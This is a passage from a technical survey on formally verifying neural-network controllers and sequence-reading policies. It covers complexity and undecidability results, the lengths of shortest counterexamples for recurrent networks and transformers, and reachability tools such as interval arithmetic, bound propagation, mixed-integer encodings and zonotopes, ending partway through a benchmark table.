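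With the flag in place, some start reaches the target exactly when the machine accepts some tape within the corresponding time, so the difficulty of the network problem follows from known results about Turing machines. Without a time bound, the problem is undecidable because the halting problem, the question of whether a given machine ever stops, is undecidable. This holds even with a single start, so the undecidability doesn't come from having infinitely many starts to check. It also holds for a single fixed network, since some Turing machines can run any program written on their tape.

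Approximate answers are no easier to get. Estimating an output's lowest possible value with an error below 1/4 is NP-hard when T is written in unary, NEXP-hard when T is written in binary, and undecidable without a bound.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm conclude that verification gets harder as a network gets deeper or the number of steps grows, but not as the network gets wider. The claim about width needs a qualification, because Sälzer and Lange's hard networks have a single hidden layer that gets wider as the puzzle grows. Great depth or great width is enough to make verification NP-hard, but only the number of steps takes it beyond NP. Verification takes polynomial time for networks of width 1, and its complexity at width 2 is unknown.

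### Earlier results on closed loops

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that reachability in a closed loop is undecidable, even with a trivial plant whose next state is the controller's output. They used this plant because researchers already knew that a sufficiently complicated one makes the problem undecidable even without a controller.

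The controller imitates a two-counter machine, a program with numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it or jumps to another line if the counter is zero. No algorithm can determine which of these programs halt. The closed loop's state consists of the current line number and the two counters, and each application of the network executes one line. Each line has its own group of neurons, and the groups run in parallel. Only the group for the current line changes the state while the others copy it, and the last layer subtracts the extra copies. Six hidden layers, whole-number weights and the single starting state (0, 0, 0) are enough for this construction.

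The two undecidability proofs make different assumptions. In Schilling and Zimmermann's construction, the counters can grow without limit. The numbers in the four-number network stay between 0 and 1 but may need unlimited precision. If both range and precision were limited, the closed loop would have only finitely many states, so reachability would be decidable.

Even when the problem is undecidable, an algorithm can sometimes be guaranteed to find a violation if one exists. For a plant that is trivial or follows different linear rules in different situations, the algorithm can compute the exact reachable set after each step until it finds a violation, though it may run forever if there is none. Schilling and Zimmermann proved this for a broader class of plants, those that Büchi automata can describe, which includes models of adaptive cruise control.

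Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, studied a different question: whether a closed loop is globally asymptotically stable. This means that every run converges to zero and that runs starting close enough to zero stay close to it. The running example isn't stable in this sense, because the run from 0.5 climbs towards 1.25. Korda considers loops of the form

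x' = Ax + Bψ(x),

where ψ is a ReLU network and A and B are matrices, so the plant is linear. He proved that stability is undecidable even for these loops.

The proof relies on an earlier theorem about systems that multiply the state by a matrix and then limit each component to the range from −1 to 1. Stability is undecidable for these systems, and two ReLUs can produce the limit:

sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

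When A is zero and B is the identity matrix, the network alone determines the system's dynamics. The theorem assumes exact rational weights, requires convergence from every point in the space, and puts no limit on the number of state variables. It implies that no algorithm can compute in advance how large a stability certificate Korda's own method will need.

According to *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), deciding whether a closed loop is stable is in general NP-hard, even when its network has only one neuron.

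### Smooth activations and a tolerance

Many networks use smooth activation functions such as tanh or the sigmoid instead of ReLU. Fixing which neurons are active no longer helps, because these functions have no linear pieces. The equation y = tanh(z), for example, is equivalent to y·(e^{2z} + 1) = e^{2z} − 1, which contains an exponential.

Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide all exact questions about networks that use ReLU, tanh, the sigmoid and a logarithmic version of ReLU. Bollig considers a specification language for these networks that includes "for all" and "there exists". Deciding statements in this language is equivalent to deciding statements about real numbers that involve addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can do this, and the problem is still open. But the language is rich, so simple reachability questions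 might be easier.

Researchers avoid this problem by allowing a tolerance δ. In the version that Bournez, Cohen and Wurm use, the verifier must answer

- "yes" if some start leads to within δ of the target set,
- "no" if every start leads to a point more than 2δ away from it.

In all other cases, either answer is acceptable.

In the running example, let the target set contain all states of at least 1.25, and let δ be 0.02. The highest state after one step is 1.2, which is 0.05 away from the target, so the verifier must answer "no". The highest state after two steps is 1.24, which is only 0.01 away, so the verifier must answer "yes" even though no run ever reaches the target.

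Approximate arithmetic is enough because of the tolerance. For a single application of the network, a checker takes a proposed start and computes the output to within δ/4. It accepts if the result is at most 1.5δ from the target. The computed distance is at most 1.25δ in a "yes" case and more than 1.75δ in a "no" case, so the threshold separates the two.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm proved that the problem is still NP-complete for networks of width 6 with any of the common smooth activations. They start from a ReLU network of width 4 and add two neurons per layer. In each layer, two neurons approximate a ReLU, and the other four pass on the stored numbers using an almost straight part of the activation curve. The result also holds over many steps if the number of steps, T, is written in unary. If T is written in binary, the complexity is unknown because the required precision grows so fast.

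### What the theorems do not show

These are worst-case results, and the hard networks in the proofs are designed to encode puzzles or simulate computers. Networks trained to control something may be much easier to verify, but the theorems don't guarantee this. Katz and colleagues also built a practical verifier, Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear programmes. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input and corrects the inconsistencies as it goes. Sometimes it has to consider separately the cases where a neuron is active and where it is inactive, but *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many problems don't require this. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the networks of a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu, and reported that it could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

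The number of undecided neurons, those that could be either active or inactive, is often a better guide to difficulty than the size of the network. In the two-step example, only one neuron was undecided, so checking two cases was enough. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm say that this number determines how much computation complete verifiers need in practice, and they list its effect on complexity as an open problem.

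They also point out that their simulation depends on magnifying small differences, since removing a digit multiplies the stored number by 4. A map that never increases the distance between two states couldn't do this. They believe verification within a step bound is easier for such maps than the NEXP result suggests, but they haven't proved it.

The proofs also make the strong assumption that arithmetic is exact. A double-precision number has 53 significant bits, or about 26 base-4 digits, so it can store only about 26 cells of tape. Errors also grow as digits are removed. After 27 removals, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ times larger and would exceed the stored number. The proofs therefore establish little about controllers that run with rounding errors or disturbances.

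The networks in the many-step results also receive no new input after the start. Separate complexity results cover recurrent networks and transformers that read an input at every step.

Verification is much simpler when the plant has finitely many states and the policy has finite memory. To check a safety property, a model checker starts from the initial states, marks every reachable state and stops when it finds no new ones. It handles each state and transition at most once, so the running time grows linearly with their number. It needs no preset limit on the number of steps, because a shortest run to a bad state never repeats a state and so has at most N − 1 steps in a system with N states.

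In principle, exhaustive search can settle the question for any controller and plant model that run on a digital computer. But a state described by four 64-bit numbers has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷, which is far too many to search. Dividing the range of each number into 100 intervals leaves 100 million cells, which a computer can search. Each cell stands for many states, so a path through the cells that breaks the specification may be a spurious counterexample, meaning that the real system can't follow it.

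## How long can the shortest violating input be for policies that read sequences?

Many policies read a new observation at every step and base each action on the whole sequence so far, unlike the iterated networks in those proofs. A counterexample for such a policy is a sequence of observations, and an exhaustive search must check sequences up to the length of the shortest counterexample to find one.

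### Violations as accepted words

Theorists usually assume that observations come from a finite set of symbols, called the alphabet, and they call a finite sequence of symbols a word. To verify a policy, they combine it with a monitor for the specification to form a recogniser that accepts exactly the words on which the policy violates the specification. The emptiness problem is to decide whether a recogniser accepts no words. Any word this recogniser accepts is a counterexample, so the shortest accepted word is the shortest counterexample. Finite words are enough for safety properties, because their counterexamples are finite.

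*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) gives the example of a transformer that should accept a word only if a value comes immediately after every key. The recogniser accepts a word if the transformer accepts it and some key has no value immediately after it. In a closed loop, the recogniser must also reject words that the plant can't produce.

### Recurrent networks

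A recurrent network stores what it has read in its hidden state, and each new symbol changes that state by a fixed rule. If the hidden state consists of D numbers with k bits each, it has kD bits and can take at most 2^(kD) different values. The network is therefore equivalent to a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*.

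A shortest accepting run never repeats a state, because deleting the symbols between two visits would give a shorter accepted word. With 2^(kD) states, the shortest accepted word therefore has at most 2^(kD) − 1 symbols. Adding a monitor with m states raises the number of combined states to m · 2^(kD).

A network reaches this limit if its hidden state is a binary counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 with every symbol, and the network accepts only when all the bits are 1. Its shortest accepted word has exactly 2^(kD) − 1 symbols, where kD is the number of bits in the hidden state. That is 4,294,967,295 symbols for a hidden state of four 8-bit numbers. A hidden state of 128 numbers with 16 bits each has about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶ possible values.

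This argument fails if the numbers can have unlimited precision. The emptiness problem for recurrent networks is then undecidable, a result Bollig covers.

### Transformers with hard attention

A transformer keeps a separate vector for every position in the input. Its attention layers update each vector with information from other positions. To update one position, a layer gives each position a score. Most real transformers use softmax attention, which averages the vectors, weighting each in proportion to e^score.

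Bergsträßer and colleagues study unique-hard attention, a simpler kind of attention that copies only the vector with the highest score. If several positions tie, a fixed rule selects the leftmost or the rightmost one. A mask can restrict the choice to earlier positions. The transformer accepts a word if a weighted sum of the numbers in the last position's final vector is positive.

They proved that the emptiness problem for these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete. The proof relies on small transformers that accept only very long words, and it starts from a binary counter. In their 4-bit example, the alphabet consists of 0, 1, #, a, b and c, and the transformer accepts words such as

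0000a#0001b#0010a#0011b# … 1110a#1111b#

Each block has a 4-bit address, a letter and the separator #. The addresses must count from 0000 to 1111, and the letters in neighbouring blocks must form one of the pairs ab, ba, bc and cb. There are 16 blocks of 6 symbols, so every accepted word has 96 symbols.

Attention layers check the counting. The first few layers collect the four bits of each address at the # that follows it. In the next layer, all earlier # positions tie for the highest score, and the rightmost one wins, so each # receives the vector of the # just before it. The transformer now has two neighbouring addresses in one place. The second address is one higher than the first if, for some k,

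- the lowest k − 1 bits have changed from 1 to 0,
- the next bit has changed from 0 to 1,
- all higher bits are the same.

Going from 0101 to 0110, for example, k is 2. Going from 0111 to 1000, k is 4.

Another layer compares each letter with the nearest earlier letter in the same way. Two more checks require the first address to be 0000 and the last to be 1111. Finally, a layer searches for positions where a check failed, and the transformer accepts the word if there are none.

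Under the allowed pairs, every second letter must be b and each of the other eight can be a or c, so the transformer accepts 512 words. A search that tried every word in order of length would find nothing up to length 95, and there are 6⁹⁶, or about 5 × 10⁷⁴, words of length 96.

With n-bit addresses, the shortest accepted word consists of 2^n blocks of n + 2 symbols. It has 224 symbols for n = 5 and more than 23 million for n = 20, although the size of the transformer grows only polynomially with n.

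### Stacking rows of blocks

The words become far longer if the address restarts at zero after reaching its maximum. Each pass through the addresses then forms a row, and blocks with the same address form a column. An attention layer can score positions by the number of matching address bits, so positions with the same address score highest. The rightmost of these belongs to the previous row. The transformer can therefore compare each block with its left neighbour and with the block above it.

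These two comparisons are enough to build a much larger counter. Let each row represent a binary number with 2^n digits, lowest digit first, and let the letter in each block record a digit and a carry. The transformer checks three conditions:

- The carry is 1 in the first column. In every other column, it is 1 exactly when the block to the left has digit 1 and carry 1.
- All digits in the first row are 0. In later rows, a digit differs from the one above it exactly when the carry above it is 1.
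- The last block of the word has digit 1 and carry 1.

The first two conditions make each row's number equal to the previous row's plus 1. The last condition holds only if every digit in the final row is 1, so the rows must run from zero to the largest number with 2^n binary digits, which takes 2^(2^n) rows.

| Address bits n | Symbols in one row | Rows | Symbols in the shortest accepted word |
|---|---|---|---|
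| 2 | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 40 | 256 | 10,240 |
| 4 | 96 | 65,536 | 6,291,456 |
| 5 | 224 | 4,294,967,296 | 962,072,674,304 |
| 6 | 512 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 9.4 × 10²¹ |

This counter simplifies a construction by Bergsträßer and colleagues, in which each row records the tape of a Turing machine and the next row records the tape one step later. An emptiness question can therefore encode any computation that uses exponential memory, which makes the problem EXPSPACE-hard. When the machine counts in binary, the shortest accepted word has at least 2^(2^n) symbols.

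The shortest accepted word has length at most doubly exponential in the size of the transformer. Bergsträßer and colleagues show this by translating the transformer into an LTL formula that is at most exponentially larger. Every satisfiable LTL formula is satisfied by some word of length at most exponential in the formula's size, which gives the doubly exponential bound. A verifier can search for the word without storing all of it, so exponential memory is enough even though the word may be doubly exponentially long.

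A recurrent network needs a large hidden state to accept the same words. If the hidden state has kD bits, the shortest accepted word has fewer than 2^(kD) symbols. The network therefore needs at least 40 bits for n = 5 in the table, more than a thousand for n = 10, and more than a million for n = 20.

Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same words is also EXPSPACE-complete. This question arises when an engineer replaces a policy with a compressed copy. The shortest word on which they differ can be as long as the words in the table, for example when one transformer accepts those words and the other accepts nothing.

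### How the result depends on the kind of attention

The stacked counter needs rightmost tie-breaking, because with leftmost tie-breaking a block's search for its own address returns the first row instead of the row just above. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that if every layer attends only to earlier positions and selects the leftmost in a tie, the emptiness problem is in NEXP. The LTL formula for such a transformer needs only one temporal operator, "at some earlier position". If any word satisfies such a formula, then so does some word whose length is polynomial in the size of the formula, so the shortest accepted word is at most exponentially long in the size of the transformer.

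Hard attention is an idealisation of softmax attention when one score is well above the others. If one position's score is 10 higher than all the others, softmax gives it about 96% of the weight among 1,000 positions, but only about 2% among a million, because the many small weights add up. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) shows that softmax can imitate hard attention if the scores are multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of positions. A trained network has fixed weights, so its imitation of hard attention may fail on long enough inputs.

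Rounding also affects this length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) studies softmax transformers without positional encodings, the extra inputs that usually mark each symbol's position. If these transformers round every number to a fixed precision, including those inside attention, the shortest word that distinguishes two of them is at most exponentially long in their size, so the double exponential doesn't carry over to them. The single exponential can't be improved, because a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly the words that contain at least 2^p copies of the letter a. With 16 bits, its shortest accepted word has 65,536 symbols.

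For a similar model, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give an explicit length C such that two transformers with the same outputs on all words of up to C symbols have the same outputs on all words. An automaton can track whether the two have ever disagreed, and it never returns to a state it has left. The shortest word on which they disagree therefore can't be longer than the automaton's longest chain of states.

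In principle, C makes checking finitely many words enough for a proof that covers all lengths. But Henry and colleagues say the constants are too large for realistic numbers. They give two formulas and use the smaller result. One includes the number of representable values raised to the power d + 1, where d is the size of an attention head's vectors. For 8-bit numbers and d = 16, this factor alone is 2¹³⁶, or about 9 × 10⁴⁰.

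#### Counting makes the problem undecidable

Unique-hard attention copies one vector, so it can't average over many positions. Averaging lets a transformer count, because giving all positions equal weight yields the fraction that contain a given letter. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) notes that transformers with leftmost-hard attention can't determine whether a word contains more a's than b's. Softmax attention can count, and so can average-hard attention, which averages over all positions that tie for the highest score.

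*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that the emptiness problem is undecidable for both kinds of attention. Two layers are enough, without masking or positional encodings, if the arithmetic has unlimited precision. These transformers can test any polynomial equation or inequality in the number of times each letter occurs. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, so none can decide whether such a transformer accepts at least one word.

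Even a short equation can have a very large smallest solution. Suppose a transformer accepts a word with A copies of a and B copies of b if B is at least 1 and

A² = 61B² + 1.

The smallest solution is A = 1,766,319,049 and B = 226,153,980, so the shortest accepted word has almost two billion letters.

Yang and colleagues found that the problem stays undecidable with less precision. Their transformers round everything outside attention to a fixed number of bits, but not the values inside attention. These transformers are equivalent to programs in C-RASP, a small language that counts how often a condition has held so far and compares the counts. Although C-RASP can only add and subtract counts, it can check a multiplication if the word sets out the working. For 2 · 3 = 6, the word is

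xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

without the spaces. At every y, the program checks that there have been two more z's than Z's, because there are two x's. At every Y, it checks that the numbers of z's and Z's are equal. Each of the three groups must therefore contain two z's, which makes six in total.

Because emptiness is undecidable, there is also no computable limit on the length of the shortest accepted word. If there were, an algorithm could decide emptiness by testing every word up to that length.

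The earlier work by Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange also found the problem undecidable in general, using average-hard attention and more powerful positional encodings. It remains undecidable if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the input length. If the number of bits is fixed, as in a quantised network, the problem is decidable but NEXP-hard, and it is in NEXP if the positional encoding is periodic. This is consistent with the EXPSPACE result because the transformers in the earlier work use neither masks nor leftmost or rightmost tie-breaking.

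| Policy | Emptiness problem | Length of the shortest accepted word |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with D numbers of k bits | Decidable | At most 2^(kD) − 1 |
| Unique-hard attention to earlier positions, rightmost in a tie | EXPSPACE-complete | Up to doubly exponential |
| Unique-hard attention to earlier positions, leftmost in a tie | In NEXP | At most exponential |
| Softmax attention, fixed precision throughout, no positional encoding | Decidable | Up to exponential |
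| Softmax or average-hard attention, unrounded inside attention | Undecidable | No computable limit |

### A fixed context window

Deployed transformers have a context window, which limits how many symbols they can read at once. There are only finitely many inputs within this limit, so the problem is decidable for every kind of attention. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that, for the transformers in their undecidability proof, the problem with a length limit is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary. The unary version fits practice better because a computer can read a whole window and run the transformer on it.

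Finding a violating input may still be infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of length 10.

The verdict also depends on the window size. A policy whose recogniser is the 4-bit counter complies with its specification when the window is 95 symbols long but violates it when the window is 96. An engineer who enlarges the window therefore has to verify the policy again.

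### Extracting an automaton

Checking a finite automaton is much easier than checking a network, so some researchers first try to extract an automaton from the network. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav developed a way to do this for recurrent networks. The algorithm queries the network to find out whether it accepts certain words, then builds an automaton that fits the results. It then searches for a counterexample, a word on which the automaton and the network give different results, and uses it to correct the automaton.

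Suppose a network raises an alarm after reading three 1s in a row. If the algorithm has tried only words of up to two symbols, it may propose an automaton that never raises the alarm. The word 111 is a counterexample, so the algorithm adds states that count consecutive 1s. But if the network needed a thousand 1s, a search of short words would find no disagreement, and the algorithm would keep the wrong automaton.

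A violation found in the automaton is easy to check by running the network on the same word. A proof that the automaton is compliant applies to the network only if the automaton accepts every word that the network accepts.

Extracting an automaton from a transformer is harder because the automaton can be enormous. Any automaton that accepts at least one word accepts one with fewer symbols than the automaton has states. An automaton for the stacked counter with n = 5 therefore needs more than 962 billion states.

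*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) studies an approximate version. A weighted automaton assigns a number to each word, such as its probability. The learning method fills in a table with a row for each possible beginning of a word and a column for each possible ending, each up to θ symbols long. For an alphabet of A symbols, the table has on the order of A^(2θ) entries, or about 6 × 10¹⁸ for a vocabulary of 50,000 and θ = 2. Because the table is so large, the method has not yet been tried on real transformers.

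### Checking transformer programs

Another approach is to train a transformer whose computation people can read. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) examined Transformer Programs, whose restricted architecture lets software convert the trained network into Python code. They trained programs for nine small tasks, such as sorting, reversing and adding.

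Lee and colleagues' verifier translates the program and the task's specification into logical constraints for one input length. Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, then searches for an input that gives a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues accept this counterexample only if the Python program gives the wrong answer when they run it on that input.

One task was to report, at each position, how many times that position's value occurs in the input. A trained program answered every sampled test input correctly, but the verifier found that it failed on seven copies of the number 4. The code showed that the program counted seven copies correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had required a seven.

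Lee and colleagues then ran another program of the same design on all 335,922 inputs with one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It failed on 42, about one in 8,000. They then added examples with larger counts to the training data and trained five new programs, which all answered every one of those inputs correctly.

The checks found errors in six of the best programs for the nine tasks after all changes to training. Some counterexamples were very short. The program that ranks values by frequency failed on an input with two values, the addition program on a sum of two one-digit numbers, and the reversal program on a list of three values. The reversal program had answered 99.79% of the sampled test inputs correctly.

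The solver quickly became too slow as inputs grew longer. For a task that compares how often different values occur, it took about 100 minutes on inputs with six values and didn't finish in eight hours on inputs with seven. There are only 279,936 inputs with seven values, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on all of them. But each additional value multiplies the number of inputs by six, so checking every input with 20 values would require about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ runs.

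A check of this kind also proves nothing about longer inputs. Trained transformers can succeed on short inputs and fail on longer ones. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers trained on lengths of up to 50 still worked at length 150, and others in which transformers trained on lengths of up to 40 worked at length 500. But they add that performance always degrades at long enough lengths.

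In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) developed a method that covers all input lengths at once for C-RASP programs. A C-RASP program can recognise balanced brackets, for example, by counting the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts the word if closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and the two counts are equal at the end.

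Each count can be a running total that changes by at most 1 with each symbol. Jiang and colleagues use this to translate C-RASP into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that process one input at a time. The model checker Kind 2 then tries to prove that a condition holds at every step, however long the input is. The condition might be that whenever a word ends, a second program accepts it if the first does. If the condition fails, Kind 2 returns a run from which they read off the violating word.

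Since emptiness is undecidable for C-RASP, no such tool can succeed on every program. Jiang and colleagues tested theirs on 18 languages by searching for a smaller program equivalent to a given one. When a candidate wasn't equivalent, the counterexample from Kind 2 guided the next round of the search. The search succeeded within 300 seconds for 15 languages, and the equivalence checks took 10 to 91 seconds in total per language. For balanced brackets, 21 rounds of checking took 41.7 seconds. The search succeeded for brackets nested at most two deep, but ran out of time for depths of 3 and 12.

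These proofs cover every input length, but they apply to C-RASP programs that people wrote or that the search constructed from examples. Verifying a trained transformer this way would first require extracting an equivalent C-RASP program from it, and Jiang and colleagues know of no method that does so.

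## How do tools prove safety over a fixed number of steps?

For controllers in a feedback loop, most tools fix the number of steps in advance and compute an over-approximation of the set of reachable states at each step. The basic operation is bounding the result of a single step.

### Bounding one step

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound for every number through the network and the plant. In the running example, the first step takes starting states between 0 and 1 to states between 0 and 1.2. For the second step, interval arithmetic puts 1.2x between 0 and 1.44 and u(x) between −0.2 and 0, so it bounds the next state between −0.2 and 1.44. The true range is 0 to 1.24. The specification "always |x| at most 1.25" therefore holds, but the upper bound of 1.44 is too loose to prove it.

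Linear bound propagation gives tighter results because its bounds still depend on x. Li and colleagues describe how the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN encloses each operation between two linear functions of its inputs. Weights and biases are already linear, so in a ReLU network only the ReLUs need approximating. For ReLU(x − 1) with x between 0 and 1.2,

- the line x/6 lies above the function and meets it at both ends of the range;
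- every line s(x − 1) with a slope s between 0 and 1 lies below it.

In this range the closed loop is x' = 1.2x − ReLU(x − 1). The upper line gives x' ≥ 1.2x − x/6, which is never negative. The lower line gives x' ≤ 1.2x − s(x − 1). With s = 0 this is at most 1.44, but with s = 1 it becomes 0.2x + 1, which is at most 1.24. Whether the proof succeeds therefore depends on the slope s. The "alpha" in the verifier's name stands for these slopes, which the verifier adjusts to tighten the bound.

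The last step takes little computation because a linear function on a box is smallest at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which corner.

If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier uses branch and bound. It splits the box, bounds each piece, drops the pieces it has proved safe and splits the others again. In the example, one split at x = 1 is enough for any choice of slope, because the closed loop is linear on each side. The two pieces lead to states from 0 to 1.2 and from 1.2 to 1.24, which together make up the exact range. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

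Splitting takes much more computation if the tool bounds each piece with interval arithmetic alone. A piece of width w that ends at 1.2 then has the upper bound 1.24 + w, so it can be at most 0.01 wide. Covering the states from 1 to 1.2 takes 20 equal pieces. Twenty pieces per variable make 160,000 boxes for a plant with four state variables, and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for one with twelve.

### Handing the problem to a solver

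A tool can also encode the network exactly as a set of constraints and pass them to a general-purpose solver. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of neural-network certification, explains that early complete verifiers worked this way. The tool adds constraints that require a permitted input and an output that violates the property. If the solver shows that the full set has no solution, the property holds.

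One common encoding is a mixed-integer linear programme, a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. If z lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, then y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·b, y ≤ z − L·(1 − b),

where b is either 0 or 1. If b is 0, the constraints force y to be 0. If b is 1, they force y to equal z. For the second step of the example, z is x − 1, L is −1 and U is 0.2. With the further constraints x' = 1.2x − y and x' > 1.25, there is no solution, which proves the upper limit for that step.

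The solver first lets b take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear programme, and fixes b at 0 or 1 only where it has to. But every undecided neuron adds another binary variable. In experiments with neural network controllers, *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) found that solving time grew exponentially with the number of hidden layers and with the number of neurons per layer.

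### Going around the loop

To verify a closed loop, a tool repeats the one-step calculation:

1. Start with a set that contains all initial states.
2. Bound the actions that the network can choose in this set.
3. Bound the next states that the plant can reach with these actions.
4. Compare the result with the unsafe set, then return to step 2 with the new set.

If the set for one step contains every state the loop can be in at that step, so does the set for the next step. The proof is complete when the tool reaches the horizon and none of the sets overlaps the unsafe set.

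Each round also starts from the previous round's error. Interval arithmetic gives the following sets for the running example.

| Step | True range | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.2 | 0 to 1.2 |
| 2 | 0 to 1.24 | −0.2 to 1.44 |
| 3 | 0 to 1.248 | −0.68 to 1.728 |
| 4 | 0 to 1.2496 | −1.544 to 2.074 |
| 5 | 0 to 1.24992 | −2.926 to 3.032 |

The true range hardly changes, but the computed one keeps growing. For states above 1, the plant multiplies the difference between two states by 1.2 and the policy subtracts that difference once, leaving a factor of 0.2. Interval arithmetic treats the two effects as independent and adds them, giving a factor of 2.2. By step 4 the computed range also extends below −1, where the policy pushes upward by as much as 0.544, raising the upper bound at step 5 from 2.488 to 3.032. Strong corrections that stabilise the system can therefore make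 it look unstable in this analysis.

Real plants also keep moving between the controller's decisions, so checking only those moments could miss a brief violation. At each decision, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds the controller's output with CROWN, the linear bound propagation described above. It then holds this output constant while it computes a flowpipe, a tube that contains every state until the next decision.

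### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

How fast the error grows depends largely on the shape of the sets. A box stores a range for each variable and nothing about how the variables are related. Even if a car's speed and position always rise together, the box includes states with high speed and low position.

A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Quantities that share a factor move together, so zonotopes preserve linear relations. In the example, all states from 0 to 1.2 have the form 0.6 + 0.6β. A ReLU is not linear, so tools usually enclose it between two parallel lines and add a new factor for the gap. For ReLU(x − 1) these lines are x/6 and x/6 − 1/6, and the next state then lies between 0 and about 1.407. This upper bound is tighter than the box's but still above 1.25, because the lower line has to be parallel to the upper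 one.

Taylor models can represent curved sets of states because they describe the current state as a polynomial in the initial state, plus an interval for the remaining error. This suits plants whose dynamics include sines and products, but the error interval has the same weakness as a box. The polynomial also comes from a Taylor series, so it is most accurate near the point of expansion.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows how badly Taylor approximations can fail on wide sets. One example is the function 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. Its Taylor series around zero begins 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ and converges only for x between −0.2 and 0.2, so adding terms makes the approximation worse outside that range. Up to the tenth power, the series gives about −9.4 million at x = 1, where the true value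 is 1/26. The resulting enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate a function over the whole interval, and get an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range with the same degree.

The tools store their sets as polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved edges because they allow products of the factors. In one test, an oscillator had to stay within given limits for 100 steps. The Taylor version's enclosure diverged at step 17 and it returned "unknown", while the Chebyshev version proved the specification. The typical gain was smaller. With polynomials of degree 4, the Chebyshev version could handle initial sets at most 1.67 times as wide as the Taylor version could, and the two methods gave identical results for polynomial plants.

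### Unrolling the loop

A tool can prove safety over T steps by unrolling the system, a method called bounded model checking. It encodes T copies of the network and the plant, feeds the output of each copy into the next, and uses a solver to search for a run that starts in the initial set and becomes unsafe within T steps. If the encoding is exact, any solution is a real counterexample, and the absence of a solution proves safety up to step T. Unrolling preserves the connection between early and late states, which is partly lost when a tool replaces the exact set of reachable states with a simpler one after every step.

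The number of undecided neurons can grow in proportion to T, so the number of on/off combinations can grow exponentially with T. Over 15 steps, the running example has 14 undecided neurons and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. Only 15 of them can occur, because a state above 1 stays above 1. The constraints don't include this fact, so the solver has to rule out the other combinations.

Good bounds on each neuron help a tool prove safety, but they are hard to get for later steps. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) observes that even a shallow network becomes an extremely deep problem over several steps. A well-trained controller should bring the states closer to their target at every step, so the bounds should shrink too. In a comparison on a four-layer controller over just three steps, only the exact bounds shrank, and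 computing them requires solving separate mixed-integer programmes.

Researchers have unrolled some small systems much further. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) divides the input region into pieces on which the network is linear. For a pendulum controller, this method found a violation at the 51st step after about 30 minutes.

Other methods combine exact and approximate steps. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes exact sets whose complexity grows with the number of undecided neurons. It also gives an approximate version that keeps this number below a chosen limit by replacing a ReLU's two-piece graph with the triangle around it.

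*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* splits the horizon between forward and backward analysis. For a 20-step benchmark, it computes forward reachable sets for the first 15 steps, in unrolled stretches of 10 and 5 steps. For the last five, it works backwards from the unsafe set to compute a set containing every state from which the system could still become unsafe. If the forward sets avoid the unsafe set and the last forward set avoids this backward set, the system is safe for all 20 steps. Backward steps take more computation than forward ones, so forward analysis covers at least three quarters of each horizon.

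### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, has a category for closed loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth round, in which four tools ran on the same hardware and attempted some or all of 12 benchmarks. No controller had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. In the table below, "proved" and "violated" mean that at least one tool reached that result for the closed loop as specified.

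| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons (where given) | Control steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | Proved |
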